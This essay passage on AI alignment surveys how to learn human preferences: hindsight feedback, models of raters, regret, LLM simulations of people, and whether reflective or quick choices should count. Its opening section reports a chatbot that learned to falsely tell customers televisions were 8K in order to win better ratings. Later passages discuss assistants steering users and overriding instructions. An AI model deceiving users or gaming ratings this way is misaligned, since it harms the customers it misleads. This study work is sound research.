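Sometimes no amount of checking would help, because the quality of an answer depends on what happens after someone follows it. Suppose a customer asks a shop's chatbot whether a television has 8K resolution. An 8K set is worth 1 to her, any other set −1, and buying nothing 0. The shop's data don't give the resolution, but one set in five of this type is 8K. If the chatbot tells her this, she expects 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 from buying, so she doesn't buy and rates the conversation at 0. If it assures her that the set is 8K and she becomes 90 per cent sure, she expects 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, buys it, and rates the conversation at 0.8. On average, however, she gets −0.6 from the purchase. Ratings at the end of the conversation therefore favour the false assurance, even though the honest answer would be rated higher after delivery.

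In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a remedy they call hindsight simulation. After the customer decides, a language model simulates what happens next, and the rater sees the result before giving feedback. The simulator does not see the conversation, so the chatbot can't earn a better rating just by raising the customer's hopes. Liang and colleagues argue that this holds even if the simulator makes mistakes. But mistakes can still distort the ratings in harmful ways. For example, if the simulator wrongly simulates most televisions as 8K, hindsight ratings will favour selling those televisions.

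One study trained small chatbots to advise on shopping, restaurants and university courses, using 10,000 comparisons for each task. A larger language model played the customers, simulated the outcomes and made the comparisons. When it gave feedback straight after each conversation, customers' satisfaction rose during training while the real benefit to them fell. The shopping chatbot learned to falsely claim that televisions were 8K. When feedback came after the simulated outcome, both satisfaction and benefit rose.

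Liang and colleagues then tested two of the finished shopping chatbots with 200 people, 100 for each chatbot. An unsuitable purchase scored −1, no purchase scored 0, and a suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable item divided by the price paid.

| | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
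| Rating after learning whether the purchase was suitable | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, from decisions to return the item | 64% | 23% |

Before people knew the results, they rated the two chatbots almost equally, so immediate ratings missed a large difference. The study is weaker evidence about how much harm comes from training on real people's ratings, because a language model supplied all the feedback used to train the chatbots. Real raters might be less trusting than the model, but the people in this study gave the misleading chatbot 3.74 out of 5, so they were not much harder to fool.

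Hindsight helps most when results come quickly and are easy to judge. A buyer can see whether a television is 8K on the day it arrives, but to rate pension advice in hindsight, a simulator would have to predict decades of someone's life. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough for long chains of events. Hindsight can also miss bad advice against buying. In the study with people, buyers learned whether their purchase was suitable, but those who didn't buy got no new information, so a chatbot that wrongly talked them out of a good television would not have received a lower rating for it.

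### Learning the rules that raters use

Researchers can also build a better model of how raters choose, rather than giving them more information. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) does this for people deciding which of two patients should get a kidney. Its model first converts each feature of a patient into points, using rules it learns from one person's choices, such as counting two or more dependants the same as one. It then adds up each patient's points and converts the difference between the totals into the probability that the person chooses a given patient, as the Bradley-Terry formula does.

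For one participant, a patient's first dependant mattered much more than a second, and the years of life the patient would gain mattered only if the patient had no dependants. Logistic regression could not have found these rules because it gives each feature a fixed weight. The table shows how often three models correctly predicted new choices by the same people.

| Model | First study (15 people) | Second study (40 people) | Simulated people |
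|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage rules | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Logistic regression | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Drift-diffusion, which also uses response times | 89% | 88% | not tested |

The two-stage model predicted clearly better than fixed weights only for simulated people, whom Cousins and colleagues had programmed to use rules of this kind. For real people, fixed weights predicted about equally well, so these results are little evidence that real people used the rules the model found. The model also gives each patient a single score, so it can't represent someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, as the person who counted the features of three flats did.

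Even a rule that correctly describes someone's choices may not reveal what they value. A participant who ignores the number of dependants may be saving effort, or may believe that a parent of three has no stronger claim to a kidney than a parent of one. Cousins and colleagues make a good case that people should be able to inspect the rules, since the participant could then explain why they ignored it.

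### Response times

Response times can also separate a cautious rater from one who sees a clear difference. Suppose two raters compare answers A and B by taking mental samples, each of which favours one answer. The first rater's samples favour A 70 per cent of the time, and she waits until one answer is two ahead. The second rater's samples favour A 84.5 per cent of the time, and he decides after one. Both pick A 84.5 per cent of the time, so the Bradley-Terry formula gives A the same lead of 1.7 for both. But she needs about 3.4 samples on average and he needs only one, so she takes longer to decide. Drift-diffusion models apply the same idea to evidence that builds up continuously.

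Response times don't separate a strong preference from an easy comparison, since both lead to quick choices. A rater who spends ten minutes hunting for the error in the medical answer is slow because the error is hard to find, but a model that treats slowness as indifference would infer that she hardly cares about the error. Long answers also take longer to read. In the kidney studies, the drift-diffusion model predicted choices slightly less well than logistic regression, which did not use response times. But the studies did not test the main reason for using response times, which is that they might improve estimates of how strongly people prefer one patient to another.

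### Judging by regret

Raters also compare short clips of behaviour, for example when developers train robots. Researchers usually assume that raters prefer the clip with the larger sum of rewards. Suppose a delivery robot loses 1 point per step and gains 10 on arrival. Two clips each show it taking three steps, starting five steps from its destination. It moves towards the destination in clip A and away from it in clip B. Both clips add up to −3, so under this assumption raters should be indifferent, but nearly anyone would pick A.

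W. Bradley Knox and colleagues proposed in 2022 that people judge such clips by regret:

regret = best total possible from the start − (rewards in the clip + best total possible from its end).

From the start, the robot can get 10 − 5 = 5. Clip A leaves it two steps away, so its regret is 5 − (−3 + 8) = 0. Clip B leaves it eight steps away, so its regret is 5 − (−3 + 2) = 6, and raters should prefer A. Knox and colleagues found that regret predicted people's real preferences better than summed reward did. They also proved that an observer with unlimited comparisons from raters who judge by regret could recover an equivalent reward function, but that in several settings this isn't guaranteed if raters judge by summed reward.

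But to work out regret, a rater has to know the best way to continue after each clip. The usual model assumes that raters ignore what happens after a clip ends, while the regret model assumes that they foresee it perfectly. A rater who looked only one step past the end of each clip would not see the robot arrive in either, and would again be indifferent. A model with an adjustable planning depth might fit raters better than either extreme.

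### Do language models expect people to make mistakes?

Developers often use language models in place of human raters, as Liang and colleagues did. Such a model should make the choices a person would make, including the poor ones. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, using 9,831 choices between gambles that people had already made and asking five models which gamble a person would take.

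When GPT-4o reasoned step by step before predicting people's choices between gambles, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the rule of always taking the gamble with the higher average payoff. People's actual choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with that rule, and 0.61 with GPT-4o's predictions. Liu and colleagues found much the same pattern when they asked the models what share of people would take each gamble. This suggests that the pattern did not arise just because the models named the most likely choice each time, which would make people look more consistent than they are.

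It is less clear that reasoning made the predictions worse. For three of the four models that Liu and colleagues tested both with and without reasoning, the average squared error was higher with reasoning. But they averaged many answers from each of those three models without reasoning and took only one with reasoning, and a single answer can't match a 60–40 split. The fourth model, GPT-4o, gave one answer in both conditions, and its error fell with reasoning.

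Liu and colleagues also tested the reverse inference, from choices to preferences. People in an earlier experiment had ranked 47 choices between bundles of sweets by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked a particular sweet. GPT-4o's ranking correlated with theirs at 0.97. The people's ranking almost exactly matched the one implied by assuming that choosers are rational apart from some noise. Both people and language models therefore seem to interpret choices as if others rarely made systematic mistakes. So a developer who checks a simulated rater by asking whether its choices look human may miss the problem.

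### Have newer models changed this?

Models released since then mostly follow the textbook rule of choosing the option with the highest average payoff even more closely. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) reports that in six of seven model families, the newer model followed average payoffs more closely than the older one. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), GPT-5.2 took gambles worth more on average than the sure alternative 99 per cent of the time, and gambles worth less 3 per cent of the time. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that switching on step-by-step reasoning made models respond more sharply to differences in average payoff.

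These studies recorded the models' own choices, so they do not show that newer models misjudge people. A model could always choose the higher average payoff and still correctly predict that people don't always do so. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* also found that the older models could already calculate average payoffs, and that the newer ones were more likely to act on them.

There is less evidence on how well language models simulate people. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) found that newer and larger models were not consistently better at simulating these attitudes, and that extra reasoning did not help GPT-5. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) used models to simulate participants in business experiments. The models made the same kinds of errors as people, but smaller ones. For example, when the best forecast would have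 ignored recent changes, people gave those changes a weight of 0.59, and every model gave them less weight.

By contrast, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) report in *Behavioral Economics of AI* that larger and more advanced models gave more human-like answers to questions about preferences, though they often gave rational answers to questions about beliefs. But the large models they compared, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, were from about the same generation as those Liu and colleagues used. The finding probably still holds, but the evidence is indirect because none of these studies repeats the original prediction task with newer models.

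### A model trained on human choices

If ordinary training gives language models too tidy a picture of people, researchers can train them on real choices instead. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes Centaur, a version of the openly available language model Llama 3.1 70B trained in this way. The researchers collected more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments, described each experiment in words, and trained the model to predict what each person did next.

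Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on people whose data they had kept out of training. On average, it assigned a probability of 64 per cent to the choice a person actually made, compared with 56 per cent for Llama without the extra training and 57 per cent for the specialised psychological models. (These are geometric averages, calculated from the published scores.) Centaur predicted choices better than the specialised models in all but one of the experiments where they were compared. It also predicted choices in some kinds of experiment that it had not been trained on, including tests of logical reasoning.

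However, predicting someone's next choice from their earlier ones is easier than behaving like them. Suppose a person presses the left button 50 times and then, when it stops earning rewards, the right button 50 times. A model that predicts each choice by copying the previous one will be wrong only once after the first press, but if it were given its own choices instead of the person's, it would press the same button forever. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, had Centaur play a game like this using its own earlier choices. It adapted only weakly when the better option changed, and in some runs it never switched. Llama without the extra training predicted choices less well but adapted more naturally.

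Binz and colleagues had run a similar test on another game, in which people try unfamiliar options more when they have more turns left. Centaur's average score was 54.1, close to people's 52.8, and it explored about as much as they did. Namazova and colleagues used the same game and found that Centaur did not adjust to the number of turns left the way people do. Both results can be right, because similar total scores can come from different sequences of choices.

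Critics have also questioned whether Centaur works anything like a mind. According to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*, the psychologist Bowers and his colleagues found that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times were very different from a person's. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models behaviour but not cognition, because it proposes no mechanism. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that matching people's answers doesn't show that a system reaches them as people do.

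This objection matters to developers who want to know what raters value, because Centaur, like other models that only imitate choices, does not represent a person's values separately from their cognitive limits. Developers who only want to predict what raters will pick can ignore it.

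## Whether the valuation reached after more thought should count

A rater may pick a different answer after ten minutes of thought than after two, so developers have to decide which answer to train on. Anyone who acts for someone else can face the same problem. Suppose a publisher owes a woman money and offers her $1,000 today or $1,200 in three months. She wants the $1,000, which would pay for a weekend away with a friend, but she would choose the $1,200 if she thought about it for an hour. She has asked an assistant to reply for her, and the assistant knows her well enough to predict both answers.

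If her values are the same before and after the hour, the assistant should follow whichever answer reflects them more accurately. But during the hour she might also come to value different things, or settle something she had never decided.

### Impatience that better foresight would remove

Gabaix and Laibson hold that discounting has no normative weight if it comes from poor foresight, because it would vanish if the person were fully informed. In their noisy-forecast model, more thought also makes estimates more accurate. When a forecast keeps a fraction D of the difference between a reward and a typical reward, its expected squared error is (1 − D) × σ_u², where σ_u² is the variance among such rewards. If an hour's thought raises D from 0.8 to 0.95, the expected squared error falls by three quarters.

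This argument covers only the part of her impatience that comes from poor foresight. Suppose she also dislikes waiting, so that with perfect foresight she would value the later payment at $1,080 today. Poor foresight multiplies this by 0.8, giving $864, so she takes the $1,000. An hour's thought raises the multiplier to 0.95 and the value to $1,026, so she waits. But if she disliked waiting so much that she would value the later payment at $960 even with perfect foresight, she would be right to take the $1,000. An assistant that blamed all her impatience on poor foresight would then wrongly choose the later payment for her.

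She may also be right to answer quickly. Bernheim and colleagues call a choice improvable if a planner with the same information, full knowledge of the person's aims and a perfect ability to optimise would choose differently. An improvable choice need not be a mistake, because thinking takes effort. If finding the better choice would take an hour of her time, worth $100, and gain her only $80, she is right to answer at once. An assistant that can do the same thinking in a second doesn't have that reason to settle for the quick answer.

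### Letting her own deliberation decide

Paul Christiano argued that even a perfect record of someone's behaviour would not reveal their values without a model of their errors. He prefers to define a person's values through a process of deliberation that the person guides, rather than infer hidden values. In 2014 he described an assistant that takes whichever action its user would rate most highly after considering it at length.

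One advantage is that the assistant can check its predictions by asking the woman to take the full hour over one decision in twenty and comparing her answers with what it expected. Nobody can check a guess about a hidden utility function this way. The assistant also doesn't need to know whether she wanted the weekend because of temptation, poor foresight or a real love of travel.

However, many of her limits would remain after the hour. If she believes a false rumour that the publisher is going bankrupt, she may still believe it when the hour is up. The assistant could instead predict what she would say with more time, better information and expert help, but it can't observe that answer, and somebody would have to choose the experts.

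### Is there a rational person underneath?

Behavioural economists often treat departures from rational choice theory as mistakes, then try to reconstruct the preferences people would have acted on if they had reasoned correctly. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) object that this assumes an inner rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell.

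They imagine a "SuperReasoner" with ordinary human feelings but full attention, complete information, unlimited reasoning ability and perfect self-control. In a cafeteria, the SuperReasoner might prefer cake when the cake is at the front and fruit when the fruit is. Neither preference involves a reasoning error, so removing all errors need not leave one consistent preference. Similarly, after an hour's thought the woman might choose the weekend if she has just spoken to her friend, and the $1,200 if she has just looked at her bank balance.

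This is a strong objection to assuming that everyone has a complete set of consistent preferences underneath their errors, but a much weaker objection to correcting particular errors. If she misread $1,200 as $1,020, the assistant can point this out without any theory of an inner agent.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman disputed the criticism, including the claim that purified preferences have no basis in psychology. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden replied in *On the Econ within* (2016) that his response still implicitly assumed an inner rational agent. *The Econ within or the Econ above*, a later defence of purification, avoids this assumption by appealing to structural rationality (how well a person's attitudes fit together) instead of procedural rationality (how they reason). Suppose the woman cares more about reaching a savings target than about the weekend, trusts the publisher to pay, and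 takes the $1,000 anyway. An assistant can see that these attitudes conflict without assuming that there is a better reasoner inside her. But the conflict doesn't show which attitude should change, since she could also resolve it by giving up the savings target.

Sugden would change the aim instead. *Robert Sugden’s The Community of Advantage*, by Collins, describes Sugden's attempt to replace the utilitarian basis of economics with a contractarian one, which looks for arrangements that each person could agree to. Sugden values people's opportunities to get whatever they turn out to want, however much that varies. On this view, the assistant should take the $1,000 as she asked, though it could look for better offers first.

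### Preferences that thinking creates

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hold that people construct preferences from their reasons and values. They suggest modelling a decision in three stages, in which a person evaluates the options by each value separately, weighs the values against one another where possible, and then decides. The woman values the weekend for friendship and the $1,200 for security. If she has never weighed these two values against each other, her answer after an hour may be a new preference rather than a more accurate report of an old one.

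Sometimes weighing the options produces no ranking. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who must choose between a democratic country where they risk severe poverty and a secure country without political freedom. This person may prefer neither and yet not be indifferent. Philosophers test for this by slightly improving one option. If the person were exactly indifferent, an extra $100 in one country should make them prefer it, but it probably won't. The test isn't conclusive, because the $100 might also make no difference to someone who has a preference but can't yet tell what it is.

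For these reasons, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would align a general-purpose assistant with the norms of its role instead of its user's preferences, and they leave it to society to agree on the exact norms. They suggest that a good assistant does not assume it knows what someone wants. When a choice is hard, it helps the person make an informed decision without claiming to know which option is better. It also lets the person's values change through reflection, without manipulating them. This guidance is sensible when the woman is available to decide, but it helps less when the assistant must reply today and can't reach her.

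### How to tell a mistake from a preference

Bernheim and colleagues describe several ways people can choose badly. The woman may misunderstand the offer, for example by not knowing that a bank guarantees the later payment. She may understand it but fail to find the option that is better by her own standards. Or her standards may be wrong, for instance if she cares too little about saving. Bernheim and colleagues doubt that evidence could ever prove this last kind of failure. When critics say that people drink too many sugary drinks because they give health too little weight, they usually offer evidence that drinkers overlook or misjudge the risks, which is the first kind of failure. If someone knows all the risks and still thinks the drinks are worth it, repeating the risks can't prove them wrong.

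The clearest sign of a mistake is that people correct it when someone shows it to them. In *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022), Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck asked people which principles they wanted their decisions to follow, then had them choose between lotteries. When someone's choices broke a principle they had picked, the researchers let them reconsider. Many changed their choices to fit the principle, although they could have dropped the principle instead. This is good evidence that their original choices were mistakes by their own standards.

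People may also change their choice because an expert seems to expect it. An experimenter could check this by giving some people an argument for the later payment and others an equally persuasive argument for the early one. If 30 per cent of each group switched, that would show only that people are easy to persuade. The test also depends on which principles people accept, because someone who takes money early on principle, as others keep promises for their own sake, has no mistake to correct.

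Another sign is that the behaviour fades when people get more time or help. In experiments by Imas and colleagues, people who waited before choosing became more patient. But time can also let excitement fade, and the excitement may have been part of what made the weekend worth having. Thinking can even make choices worse. In a small 1993 study, Timothy Wilson and colleagues let students choose a poster to take home. Students who first analysed why they liked or disliked the posters were less satisfied with their choice a few weeks later. They may have favoured features that were easy to describe over the ones they enjoyed.

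### Three methods that disagree

Bernheim and colleagues used three methods to find improvable choices in their gambles. Someone who cared only about the average payoff would take the safer option in these gambles half the time.

| Method | Sign that a choice is improvable | Result | What the method implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check understanding | Errors in a table of the possible payments and their probabilities | People took the safer option in 67% of choices with errors and 75% of the rest | Caution does not come from misunderstanding |
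| Ask about confidence | Confidence below 50 out of 100 | People took the safer option in 43% of low-confidence choices and 78% of the rest | The willingness to gamble is the mistake |
| Compare with riskless tasks | The same pattern where one answer is plainly right | People took the corresponding option in 64% of riskless tasks, against 76% for gambles | Caution is the mistake |

The methods also gave different results for the common ratio effect (greater risk-taking when both options are unlikely to pay). The effect was 15 percentage points among choices without errors in the table and 8 points among the rest. Among low-confidence choices it reversed to −15 points, compared with 19 for the others. A similar effect of 14 points appeared in the riskless tasks, where it could only be an error.

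Bernheim and colleagues trust the check of understanding most, since low confidence often reflected the risk itself and many people mistook the riskless tasks for gambles. But this check misses many mistakes. In the riskless tasks, a quarter of all wrong choices came from people who had filled in the table correctly. In 1,614 cases, someone faced the same gamble against both the higher and the lower certain amount. In 6 per cent of these cases, the person gambled when the certain amount was higher and refused when it was lower. A steady taste for risk can't explain this, though near-indifference might. The check flagged only a quarter of these reversals.

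An assistant can correctly identify a misunderstanding and still not know what to do about it. When people filled in the table wrongly in the riskless tasks, they still chose the larger sum 65 per cent of the time. An assistant that reversed all these choices would have replaced a right answer with a wrong one in about two cases out of three. A misunderstanding is a good reason to explain the options again rather than do the opposite of what the person asked. Bernheim and colleagues also consider it worse to discard a real preference than to miss a mistake, because governments can use findings that people are mistaken to overrule them.

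### Does reflection lead to one answer?

Whether the woman's considered answer should count depends partly on whether she would always reach the same one. Suppose there are eight equally strong arguments, four for each payment, and she stops listening once one side is two ahead. She waits if the first two arguments favour waiting, but takes the $1,000 if they favour the weekend. If the arguments alternate, she hears all eight and remains undecided.

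One reply is that she should hear every argument before deciding. This solves the problem if each argument has the same force in any order, but an early argument may change how she understands a later one. The philosopher David Sobel raised a related difficulty in 1994 for the theory that what is good for people is what they would want if fully informed. To compare two lives, a person would need to know what each is like to live, but having lived one may change how they experience the other.

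It also matters who supplies the arguments. An assistant can steer her without lying, by choosing which true facts to mention. If developers train it to earn her approval after she reflects, it may learn to guide her towards conclusions that please her. To make steering harder, developers could have a second assistant argue the other side, and rely only on conclusions that she reaches whichever assistant speaks first. This doesn't help if both assistants leave out the same fact.

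More time may not settle which valuation should count. Suppose a woman is choosing between $1,200 and a weekend with a friend. After an hour she would choose the $1,200. After a day she might remember that her friend is about to move abroad, and choose the weekend. After a week she might realise that she could visit the friend next year, and go back to the $1,200. Normally she could decide when to stop by estimating the value of computation, which is how much further thought would improve her decision. But that estimate requires a standard for what counts as a better decision, and it is circular if the standard is whatever she would choose after reflection.

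Defenders of reflection can reply that many choices don't have this problem. If she misread the sum or believed a false rumour, almost any honest and careful process would correct the error, in whatever order she heard the facts. Reflection is least reliable when she weighs friendship against security, because different reasonable processes could lead her to different answers. An assistant could estimate how often she would reach the same conclusion if the order and sources of her information changed, and treat frequent differences between her conclusions as a reason to leave the choice to her.

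People's values can change without being corrected. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that preferences can drift, adapt to oppressive circumstances or change because people decide to live differently. The later preferences need not be better informed than the earlier ones. An assistant that serves only a person's present preferences may have a reason to shift them towards ones that are easier to satisfy. If it combines the preferences the person has at different times, it has to decide how much weight each deserves. Preventing manipulation requires a way to tell legitimate changes from illegitimate ones, and there is no agreed way to do this.

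### What the assistant could do

The table applies each view to the woman's case, which none of these researchers discusses.

| View | If the assistant can reach her | If it must reply without her |
|---|---|---|
| Poor foresight has no weight (Gabaix and Laibson) | Help her picture what the money would mean in three months | Take the $1,200, if poor foresight explains her impatience |
| Her deliberation defines the target (Christiano) | Ask her to think it over | Take the $1,200, if it can predict her considered answer well |
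| There may be no inner rational agent (Infante and colleagues) | Look for more offers and let her choose | Take the $1,000 |
| The role's norms come first (Zhi-Xuan and colleagues) | Explain what is at stake without claiming to know which is better | Ask the publisher for more time, and otherwise follow her instruction |

Taking the $1,200 after she has asked for the $1,000 overrides her, and the case for doing so is weak when the assistant can ask her first. Suppose the assistant is 80 per cent sure that the later payment is better for her. Waiting would gain her $80 if it is right and lose her $40 if it is wrong. Compared with taking the $1,000, acting on the prediction gains her 0.8 × 80 − 0.2 × 40 = $56 on average. If she thought for an hour and always found the right answer, she would gain an average of 0.8 × 80 = $64. The extra $8 is probably less than an hour of her time is worth.

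The assistant could also take only a minute of her time, by telling her that she usually prefers the larger payment after thinking about it and asking whether she still wants the $1,000. This lets her correct a wrong prediction and respects her authority over the decision, which the calculation leaves out. She could give a standing instruction about which answer to follow when her quick and considered answers differ. That instruction might change with more thought, but it is a better guide to how much authority she wants to give the assistant than the assistant's own theory of her values.

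Delay is useful if the publisher will keep both offers open, because she can then think it over herself. It can hurt her if the early offer might expire or her friend needs an answer. The assistant could also look for a way to give her both things she wants. If she can borrow $1,000 for three months at a total cost of $50, she can accept the later payment, go away for the weekend and have $150 left after repaying the loan. The assistant should ask her before borrowing, because she may dislike being in debt, and it could not have learned that from either of her answers about the publisher's offer.
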